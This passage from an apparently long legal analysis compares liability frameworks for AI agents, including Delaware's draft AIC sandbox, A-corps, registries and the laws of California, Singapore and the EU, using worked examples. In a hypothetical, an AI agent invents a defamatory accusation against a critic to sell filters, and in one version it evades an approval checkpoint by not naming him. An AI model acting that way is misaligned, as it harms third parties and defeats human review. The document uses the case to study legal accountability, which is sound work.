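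Clause (c) blocks two arguments that a victim might use to get around clause (a): that the AIC was merely Northlight's instrument, and that it acted as Northlight's agent. It applies only if the AIC was "adequately capitalized" at the time of the act. To qualify, the company must pass all five parts of a test:

1. It can continue in business.
2. It has enough capital for the kind of business it does.
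3. It can pay its debts as they fall due.
4. Its assets exceed its liabilities, including contingent ones, plus a minimum capital amount.
5. Its cash, including investments it can quickly turn into cash, at least equals that minimum.

The Secretary of State would set the minimum, and the draft gives no figure. Suppose it is $250,000. Northlight Storage AIC has $300,000 in assets, of which $260,000 is cash, and it owes $20,000. One morning the agent spends $20,000 of the cash on shelving:

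| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Liabilities plus minimum capital | $270,000 | $270,000 |
| Cash | $260,000 | $240,000 |
| Part 4 (balance sheet) | Passes | Passes |
| Part 5 (cash) | Passes | Fails by $10,000 |

The company is worth as much as it was the day before, but it is no longer adequately capitalised. Until more cash comes in, clause (c) does not protect Northlight from the consequences of the agent's actions. Clause (a) still applies, so a victim would have to persuade a court that the AIC was Northlight's instrument or agent. She would also need to know how much cash the company had at the time of the accident. The draft doesn't specify which side has to prove this, and the company has the accounts.

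Clause (d) lists cases in which the member is liable even if the AIC has enough capital, such as when the member used the AIC for fraud or a "willful violation of law". The definition of "willful" is unusually wide, since it includes violations by someone who should have known the law prohibited the conduct. But Northlight must have *used* the company in this way, so a fraud the agent thought up alone would probably not count.

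The other case concerns business outside the company's stated purpose. If the agent began repairing customers' refrigerated lorries and Northlight should have noticed, Northlight would be liable. This gives owners much more reason to watch what kind of business the agent is doing than to check how well it does its intended work.

### A claim for $1 million

Suppose the agent misreads a sensor and lets the cold store warm up over a weekend, ruining $1 million worth of the wholesaler's fish. The AIC had $260,000 in cash at the time and passed all five parts of the test, so clause (c) applies. Northlight itself did nothing careless.

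The company now owes $1,020,000 and has $300,000. If its creditors share the $300,000 in proportion to their claims, the wholesaler receives about $294,000 and loses the other $706,000.

However, section 81-402 also requires Northlight, as the member, to contribute more capital whenever this is necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalised. Under section 81-403, a creditor may enforce that duty on the company's behalf. Without this power, only Northlight could sue in the company's name, and it would be unlikely to sue itself.

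To pass part 4 again, the company would need assets of more than $1,270,000, which is the $1,020,000 it owes plus the $250,000 minimum. It has $300,000, so Northlight would have to add just over $970,000. The wholesaler could then collect the full $1 million. On this reading, the shield protects Northlight from a bill for $706,000, but Northlight would then have to put in more than that for the company to pass part 4 again.

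The wholesaler's lawyer would point out that the draft uses the word "must", counts even contingent liabilities and expressly gives creditors a right to enforce. The contribution is also Northlight's own debt to the company, separate from the debt for the fish. Northlight's lawyer would reply that clause (a) protects the member from paying the company's debts "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise". The lawyer could add that a section on dissolved companies limits what creditors can collect from the member to whatever the member received when the company closed, which would achieve little if the member had to cover every loss anyway.

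Northlight's reading fits the scheme's purpose better. Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that companies would join to test an autonomous business with a liability shield. But the wholesaler's reading is closer to the wording of the top-up duty, and a court could not give full effect to both provisions. The legislature could remove the conflict by stating whether the duty covers losses from lawsuits, or by capping it at the minimum capital amount.

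The same problem could arise before anyone wins a lawsuit. American bankruptcy courts usually value a contingent debt by multiplying its amount by the chance that it will fall due. The AIC started with only $30,000 to spare under part 4, so by that method a $1 million claim with a 3% chance of success would require a contribution.

Another section requires the AIC to reimburse its member for costs the member incurs in lawsuits because of its position, unless the member has breached certain duties, which do not include the duty to top up capital. Northlight could therefore pay $970,000 under a court order and ask the AIC to pay it back, which would leave the AIC short of capital again. A judge would presumably not allow this, but the drafters should rule it out in the law itself.

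Even if the wholesaler wins on every point, Northlight may not have $970,000. Northlight must prove it is adequately capitalised when it applies to the sandbox, but the continuing duty covers only the AIC's capital. Owen could take money out of Northlight later, and the wholesaler would then have to pierce a second corporate veil. The committee could reduce this risk by making liability insurance a condition of admission, which the draft permits but does not require.

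### The case for the AIC, and who is making it

Nay had already written about putting AI systems inside companies. In *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law*, published in *Science*, Gervais and Nay (2023) argued against trying to ban powerful AI. They wrote that giving it a legal form could reduce bad behaviour "by defining targets for legal action". They also proposed building legal rules into AI agents and training other AI systems to check compliance. In a newspaper article, they argued, much as Bayern did, that the laws of several states already leave room for an LLC run by AI.

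John Nay now runs Norm Ai, a company that sells AI compliance software. In July 2026 he and the Secretary of State made the case for the Delaware plan in Fortune. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Businesses can already use AI agents to trade without human involvement, and a ban is unlikely to stop them.
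2. If the United States offers these businesses no lawful home, they will move offshore and onto anonymous systems that no court can reach.
3. A company gives victims someone to sue, and its records make the agent's conduct traceable.
4. A temporary, supervised test would give legislators evidence before they decide on a permanent law.

The second step is doubtful. An operator who wants to stay anonymous will not apply to a programme that requires capital, records and a named representative. A business like Northlight, whose building and customers are in the United States, has little reason to move offshore.

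The third step depends on what the owner would have done otherwise. If Northlight ran the cold store itself, the wholesaler could already sue Northlight, and the AIC would replace that defendant with one that may be poorer. But Northlight could also put the cold store into an ordinary LLC, which would be worse for victims than an AIC because it needs no minimum capital and has no duty to record what its software does. The risk is that the AIC attracts owners who would have run the business in their own name and puts off those who would have used an empty LLC.

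Callahan also told Spotlight Delaware that no clear party is accountable when an AI agent's transaction goes wrong. As an example of such transactions, he said that Morgan Stanley lets AI agents use stock trading platforms. This is a poor example of an accountability gap, because an investment bank is easy to find and can pay.

The argument for gathering evidence is stronger, but the draft partly undermines it by keeping most of the evidence confidential. The committee must also publish a final report within six months of the last test, but the whole act would expire 36 months after becoming law. If the sandbox started on the latest permitted date and the last test ran to the end, the duty to publish could expire before the report was due.

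**The authors' interests.** The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* objects that one of the plan's two authors would run the scheme and the other's firm is helping to build it. Patibanda-Sanchez would administer the sandbox, chair the committee, choose two of its members and set the minimum capital. Norm Ai, the other author's firm, leads the public-private partnership developing the framework. It could also gain customers, since AICs would need detailed records. The Innovation Attorney's *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company* says Norm Ai's system checks each action against an agent's authority and records the result. The draft does not require companies to buy such a system.

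Delaware also has a financial interest. Corporate taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission in June that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit". The amounts would be small during the experiment, since 100 AICs would pay $100,000 in annual tax. The incentive would grow if Delaware made the AIC permanent and other states copied it, the kind of competition LoPucki warned about.

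These interests do not make the arguments wrong, and the Fortune article states both authors' positions. The interests matter most in setting the minimum capital, because a higher figure protects victims better but attracts fewer companies. It would therefore be better if the official responsible for attracting companies did not set that figure.

The plan has drawn opposition in Washington. On 26 October James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about safety assessments and the industry's involvement, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). He warned that his inquiry could lead to federal limits on what states may do with AI. TechSpot also reports that Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the liability shield is too generous and that its supporters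 have not justified it well enough.

Courts outside Delaware might not fully respect the liability shield either. The draft provides that Delaware law governs the member's liability, and courts in other states normally accept such rules for ordinary companies. The Innovation Attorney doubts whether they would do so for a company with no human making its decisions, especially if the victim lived in their state.

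### Many small companies running one model

Zucca (2026), in *Personhood for AI Entities*, raises an economic objection to any form of limited liability for AI companies. Because such companies cost almost nothing to create, an owner can divide one business among many of them, which makes a capital requirement for each company much less effective.

Suppose Northlight has 20 cold stores and $6 million in assets. Each store has a 2% chance per year of ruining $1 million worth of food, and a $12,000 annual service contract for a better alarm would remove the risk. Northlight can put all the stores into one AIC, or form 20 AICs with $300,000 each, mostly in cash. With no debts and a $250,000 minimum, every one of the 20 would be adequately capitalised. If the top-up duty does not cover lawsuits, the results are as follows:

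| | One AIC | Twenty AICs |
|---|---|---|
| Assets available to the victim of one accident | $6 million | $300,000 |
| Compensation for a $1 million loss | $1 million | $300,000 |
| Owner's expected loss per store each year | $20,000 | $6,000 |
| Is the $12,000 alarm worth buying for the owner? | Yes | No |

The alarm would prevent $20,000 a year in expected harm for $12,000, but the owner of 20 small companies would not buy it. This is the judgment-proof problem again, except that here the owner has the money and has put most of it beyond claimants' reach. Total capital is the same in both columns, so a regulator who looked only at the total would miss the difference.

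A higher minimum makes splitting less attractive. At $250,000 per company, Northlight must keep $5 million in cash across its 20 companies, compared with only $100,000 at $5,000 each. The wholesaler's reading of the top-up duty would also help, because Northlight would have to refill whichever company had the accident. But Owen could respond by also forming 20 separate members, each with little money of its own once the committee had admitted it.

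Zucca recommends combining liability across companies under common control, so that someone harmed by one cold store could collect from the other 19. During the experiment, Delaware's committee could refuse to admit 20 copies of the same business. Delaware would need an explicit rule if the AIC became permanent, as Patibanda-Sanchez hopes.

Adding up liability does not solve Zucca's other problem, which is that one faulty update could ruin the food in all 20 stores on the same night if they use the same model. The damage would be $20 million and the companies would have $6 million between them, so victims would be $14 million short even if a court treated the companies as one business.

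Zucca compares this arrangement to a securitisation, in which a lender bundles its loans and sells them to investors. Lenders must usually keep at least 5% of the risk, so that they lose something if the loans are bad. A model's developer is like the lender because it creates the risk and passes it to others. The victims are worse off than investors because they cannot put a price on the risk. In the example, 5% of the $14 million unpaid loss would be $700,000. Zucca concludes that the developer would need to bear nearly all of the $14 million to have enough reason to prevent the defect, and the full $20 million if nobody can observe how much safety work it does.

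Ordinary capital rules may not help with such rare events. Insurance regulators in Europe require enough capital to survive 99.5% of possible years, or all but the worst one in 200. If the faulty update has a one in 500 chance of happening each year, a company could meet that standard without holding any capital for that risk. Preventing the fault would not reduce the capital the company needs, so the rule would not reward prevention.

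The Delaware draft has no special rule on developers. The wholesaler could still sue the developer under ordinary negligence or product liability law, but would have to prove a defect in a model that thousands of other businesses may be using without trouble. Zucca proposes making developers liable for harm caused by defects in their models and requiring them to hold capital to pay for it. This would raise the price of models, and small developers might struggle to afford it, but it would place the cost on the only party able to correct the fault in every store at once.

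### Duties for an AI manager

A company's directors and managers normally owe it fiduciary duties. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests before their own, and the duty of care requires them to inform themselves and decide responsibly. In *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?* (2026), the law professor Robert Rhee argues that an AI system should not run a business unless it can meet such duties. He applies this principle to any person or "autonomous thing" that the law cannot subject to duty and accountability.

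The Delaware draft imposes duties of loyalty and care on the member. It lists none for the manager, which must follow the operating agreement and the law. A court might impose some, because the manager is the company's agent and agents usually owe loyalty. But the usual remedy for a breach is damages, and the draft gives the manager no property from which to pay them.

Rhee suggests that owners could write fiduciary duties into a contract and keep certain decisions for themselves. Northlight could do both in the operating agreement, for instance by forbidding the agent to favour suppliers that use software from the agent's developer and by requiring Northlight's approval for any contract above $50,000. If the agent disobeyed, Northlight could replace it. This contract would protect the owner from a disloyal agent, but it would not necessarily help the wholesaler, whose fish could spoil even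 if the agent serves Northlight faithfully.

Rhee also wants owners to monitor their AI managers closely, and expects potential liability to third parties to encourage this. Delaware's shield would weaken that incentive. If Northlight reads the draft correctly, it would pay the full cost of monitoring the cold store at weekends, but would lose at most $300,000 if nobody was watching and $1 million worth of fish thawed.

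## One harm under every framework

Larkfield is a small company that sells water filters to hardware shops. Its owner, Priya, lets an AI agent run the company's blog and tells it to get more shops to stock the filters. Joel, who tests household products for retailers, has written that Larkfield's filter removes less lead than stated on the label. The agent publishes a false claim, for which it had no source, that a rival paid Joel to fake the result. Nobody ordered the post or read it before it was published. By the time Priya takes it down, three retailers have dropped Joel, and he has lost $400,000 in work.

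Larkfield has $500,000 and no insurance that covers the post. In the two legal-entity versions, the agent runs the whole filter business through a new company that holds $100,000, and that company's owner keeps the other $400,000. An A-corp must have a human owner, so Priya owns it. In Delaware's sandbox, the owner must be a company, so Larkfield owns the artificial intelligence company (AIC).

### The answers side by side

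The table assumes Joel can show that he lost the work because of the post. The registry, as Hadfield and colleagues describe it, links each agent to a responsible party. A (P) marks a prediction, and when it appears next to a question, it applies to every answer in that row. The other answers follow from the text of a law, a draft law, official advice or a proposal, or from long-standing court rules.

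| | California | Singapore | Registry | EU | A-corp | Delaware AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom can Joel identify? | Larkfield | Larkfield | Larkfield | Larkfield | The A-corp and Priya | The AIC and Larkfield |
| Whom can he sue? | Larkfield and the model's developer | Larkfield | Larkfield | Larkfield, under national law | The A-corp, and Priya if she was at fault | The AIC, and Larkfield if it was at fault |
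| What must he prove? | A false statement and carelessness | A damaging statement about him | The same as without a registry | Whatever national law requires | A false statement and carelessness by the A-corp (P) | The same, but with knowledge and intent presumed |
| How much could he collect? (P) | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 | $100,000, or $400,000 if Priya was at fault | $100,000, or $400,000 if Larkfield was at fault or must top up the AIC |
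| Who must explain the post? | Larkfield, once he sues | A named manager, if Larkfield follows the advice | Larkfield, once he sues | Larkfield, in part, if he asks | Nobody in particular, though signed records exist | Larkfield, but to the state |
| Who has reason to prevent the next one? (P) | Larkfield and the developer | Larkfield and its managers | Larkfield | Larkfield | The AI manager and, up to a point, Priya | Larkfield, up to a point |

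Identifying the business is easy under every framework because the post appeared on its own blog, so the registry adds nothing. The frameworks differ more in what Joel has to prove. AB 316 stops Larkfield from using the agent's autonomy as a defence, but Joel still needs a legal claim. California's ordinary rule, as the state's Senate Judiciary Committee describes it, makes people responsible for injuries they cause by managing their property without "ordinary care or skill". Letting software publish posts about a business's critics without anyone reading them first probably breaks that rule. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the US Supreme Court ruled out defamation liability without fault, at least where the statement concerns a public matter. If Joel were well known enough to count as a public figure, he would have to prove much more than carelessness.

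Joel could also argue that Larkfield is liable for the agent's actions as it would be for an employee's. Larkfield probably could not avoid liability by claiming that the agent acted outside the scope of its employment, because the agent attacked Joel to sell filters.

Singapore follows English common law on defamation. Courts there presume that a damaging statement is false, and the claimant does not normally have to show carelessness. Joel would therefore have an easier case in Singapore than in California, for reasons unrelated to Singapore's framework for AI agents.

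Delaware's presumptions would help Joel too. If the agent had read the list of clients on his website, a court would presume that the AIC knew the rival was not among them. Joel could also sue in his home state, because only the AIC's business partners have to use Delaware's Court of Chancery. But if he were a public figure, the Constitution would require proof of knowledge, and a court might not accept a state presumption in its place.

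Joel can collect the full $400,000 under the first four frameworks only because Larkfield has that much. If Larkfield had only $100,000, its own limited liability would leave him as badly off as an A-corp's might.

To get more than $100,000 in the A-corp version, he must show that Priya could reasonably have prevented the harm. Nobody checked the posts, which looks careless in an ordinary business. But an A-corp is meant to let AI run a business without constant supervision, so a court might expect less of its owner. Even the $100,000 depends on the agent having signed the post with the company's digital key.

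Joel would face the same difficulty in Delaware unless the owner's duty to top up the company's capital covers court judgments, which the draft leaves unclear. If the duty covers them, Joel could collect everything.

The Delaware General Assembly draft also protects the first $100,000. It forbids payments to the owner that would leave the company short of capital, and a pending claim counts towards what the company owes. Joel still shouldn't wait too long, because the test is temporary and a company that is closing can give people with known claims as little as 120 days to respond to a written notice.

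None of the frameworks gives Joel a full explanation before he sues. Singapore advises companies to tell customers whom to contact, but Joel is not a customer. European data protection law lets him ask what information Larkfield holds about him and where it came from, and he would learn something if Larkfield had no source to give. In Delaware, Larkfield must describe in its application the risks to people who do no business with the AIC, so it should have considered somebody like Joel. But if the test fails, the draft requires a report about protecting the AIC's business partners.

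Suppose a part-time reviewer costs $8,000 a year and would remove a 5% annual chance of such a post. The expected harm is $20,000 a year, so in California Larkfield saves money by hiring the reviewer. An A-corp owner who expects to lose only the company's $100,000 would save just $5,000, so she will not hire one. If courts treat the lack of a reviewer as her own carelessness, she risks the full $400,000 and will hire one. Her incentive to prevent the harm therefore depends on how much supervision courts expect from the owner of an AI-run company, which neither proposal settles.

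### An anonymous operator with an open-weight model

Now the same accusation appears on a free blog under an invented name. Larkfield denies any connection with the agent, and Joel cannot prove one. The operator downloaded the model and runs it on a home computer.

Every framework fails in this case, at least in its voluntary form. In California, Singapore and Europe, Joel still has a legal claim but doesn't know whom to sue. As with MJ Rathbun, the host's records may lead only to a false name. A company that rents out its model might have had payment details, but the developer of a downloaded model usually doesn't know who is using it. In California, Joel could sue that developer, but he would have to prove that releasing the model was careless.

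The operator has no reason to register the agent, form an A-corp or apply to Delaware's sandbox. Singapore's framework is not aimed at the operator either, since MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) presents it as a guide for enterprises. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that people harmed by untraceable agents "have no recourse".

A compulsory check by the blog platform, as Arbel and colleagues eventually want, would help Joel more. He could then trace the operator or, if the platform had failed to check, perhaps sue the platform, which can afford to pay him. In the United States, Congress would first have to change the law that generally protects platforms from liability for their users' posts.

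An agent could also avoid the proposed check by posing as a human blogger, because Arbel and colleagues would not require any new identification from humans who act for themselves. To prevent this, platforms would have to become much better at recognising agents or identify everyone who posts, which would take away many honest people's anonymity.

### Five agents with five owners

In the next version, everyone is identifiable but the work is divided. Larkfield's agent asks a research agent for background on Joel, and the research agent invents the payment from the rival. A third agent writes the post, a fourth gives it a sharper headline, and a fifth publishes it on a trade news site. Each agent belongs to a different company, and each company has $100,000.

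According to *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, there is no settled legal framework for deciding who is liable when a chain of agents causes harm. Earlier systems of this kind stayed in laboratories and test projects, so few such cases arose.

Older rules about shared fault would still help Joel, even though AB 316 (reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*) lets each company blame the other four. California generally lets a victim collect a financial loss in full from any defendant whose fault contributed to it, and the defendants then divide the cost among themselves. Since each company has only $100,000, Joel would need to win against four of them to collect it all. The research company looks careless because its agent supplied an accusation without a source, but the company behind the headline may have done nothing wrong.

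A registry could help here by giving Joel all five names, though it would not divide the blame. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Singapore's revised framework covers multi-agent systems and third-party agents. Each company might still log only its own agent, and its managers could explain only their part of the chain.

If the five companies were A-corps, the one that signed the post would be the obvious defendant. Joel would not need to identify which copy of its agent was responsible, just as an ordinary company can be liable when nobody knows which employee caused the harm. But he would collect only $100,000 from it, and the research agent, which invented the accusation, would keep all its resources. To deter that agent, a court would have to trace the false claim back through the other companies' records and hold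 the research company liable too.

Delaware's draft presumes that an AI manager intended any act it "directed another person to take". The presumption would help Joel if Larkfield's agent had organised the whole chain. But the draft counts an AI agent as a "person" only in connection with the manager, so another company's agent may fall outside it. Legislators could easily fix this before introducing the bill.

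### Every safeguard in place

The last version returns to a single agent, and this time Larkfield has been careful. It tested the agent for weeks, let it post only on the company's blog and kept complete logs. It also set up what FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* calls "significant checkpoints", so its system held back every post that named a person until Priya approved it. The agent's post about Joel got past this check because it did not use his name. It accused "the man who tests filters for the big retailers", and everyone in the trade knew whom it meant.

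In California, Larkfield still cannot blame the agent's autonomy, but it can argue that it took ordinary care. The result may depend on whether the law treats the agent as a tool or as something like an employee. An employee who invented such an accusation would have been careless, and his employer would have to pay even if it had supervised him well. If the agent is only a tool, the court looks at Larkfield's own conduct, and Joel may get nothing.

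In Singapore, the same precautions would help Larkfield defend a negligence claim. They might not defeat a defamation claim, since Joel would not normally have to show that Larkfield was careless. In Europe, the outcome would depend on national law, because the EU's product liability rules do not cover a purely financial loss like Joel's.

Chaffer and colleagues would require insurance for riskier agents, but ordinary liability insurance pays only when the policyholder is liable. To solve the problem, compulsory insurance would have to be combined with strict liability, which *Gertz* prevents American states from imposing for many false statements.

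The legal-entity frameworks do better in this version than in any other. The agent's act counts as the company's own, so the company was careless if its agent published an accusation without evidence, even though its human owner did everything right. Joel could probably collect $100,000 from the A-corp or the AIC without proving anything about Priya or Larkfield, while in California he might collect nothing.

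He would still be $300,000 short, because limited liability protects a careful owner. The exception is Delaware, where he would collect everything if the top-up duty covers judgments, because that duty does not depend on fault. California could achieve the same result without a new kind of company by judging the agent's conduct as it would judge an employee's.

Better information about models could also change what counts as careful. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that developers regularly publish "model deployment cards", perhaps quarterly, describing how their models behave in real use, which might include how often a model oversells and how honest it is with users. If a card had shown that this model sometimes invents accusations against critics, Larkfield would struggle to argue that the post was unforeseeable, and Joel would have a stronger case against the developer. A developer cannot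 easily collect such figures for a model that people download and run themselves.

### What the frameworks share and where they differ

Nearly all the frameworks, including those that create a new legal entity, depend on a human or organisation that somebody can find. An A-corp must disclose its human owner, and a Delaware AIC must name its owner in its founding certificate. The memberless company is a partial exception because no human has to remain behind it, but Joel would still need to trace the agent to the company.

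The main difference is who bears a loss larger than the entity's assets. When Larkfield runs the agent itself, all $500,000 of its money is available to Joel if he wins. When a separate company runs the agent, Joel bears any loss that company cannot pay, unless he can hold its owner liable.

The frameworks also differ in whom their penalties are meant to deter. On this point, Delaware is closer to the human-centred frameworks than to the A-corp. A judgment against the AIC costs Larkfield its investment, which gives Larkfield a reason to restrict or replace the agent. Arbel and colleagues also want the loss of resources to deter the agent itself. This deterrent will be weaker if Priya can put another $100,000 into a new A-corp the next day and give the same agent the key.
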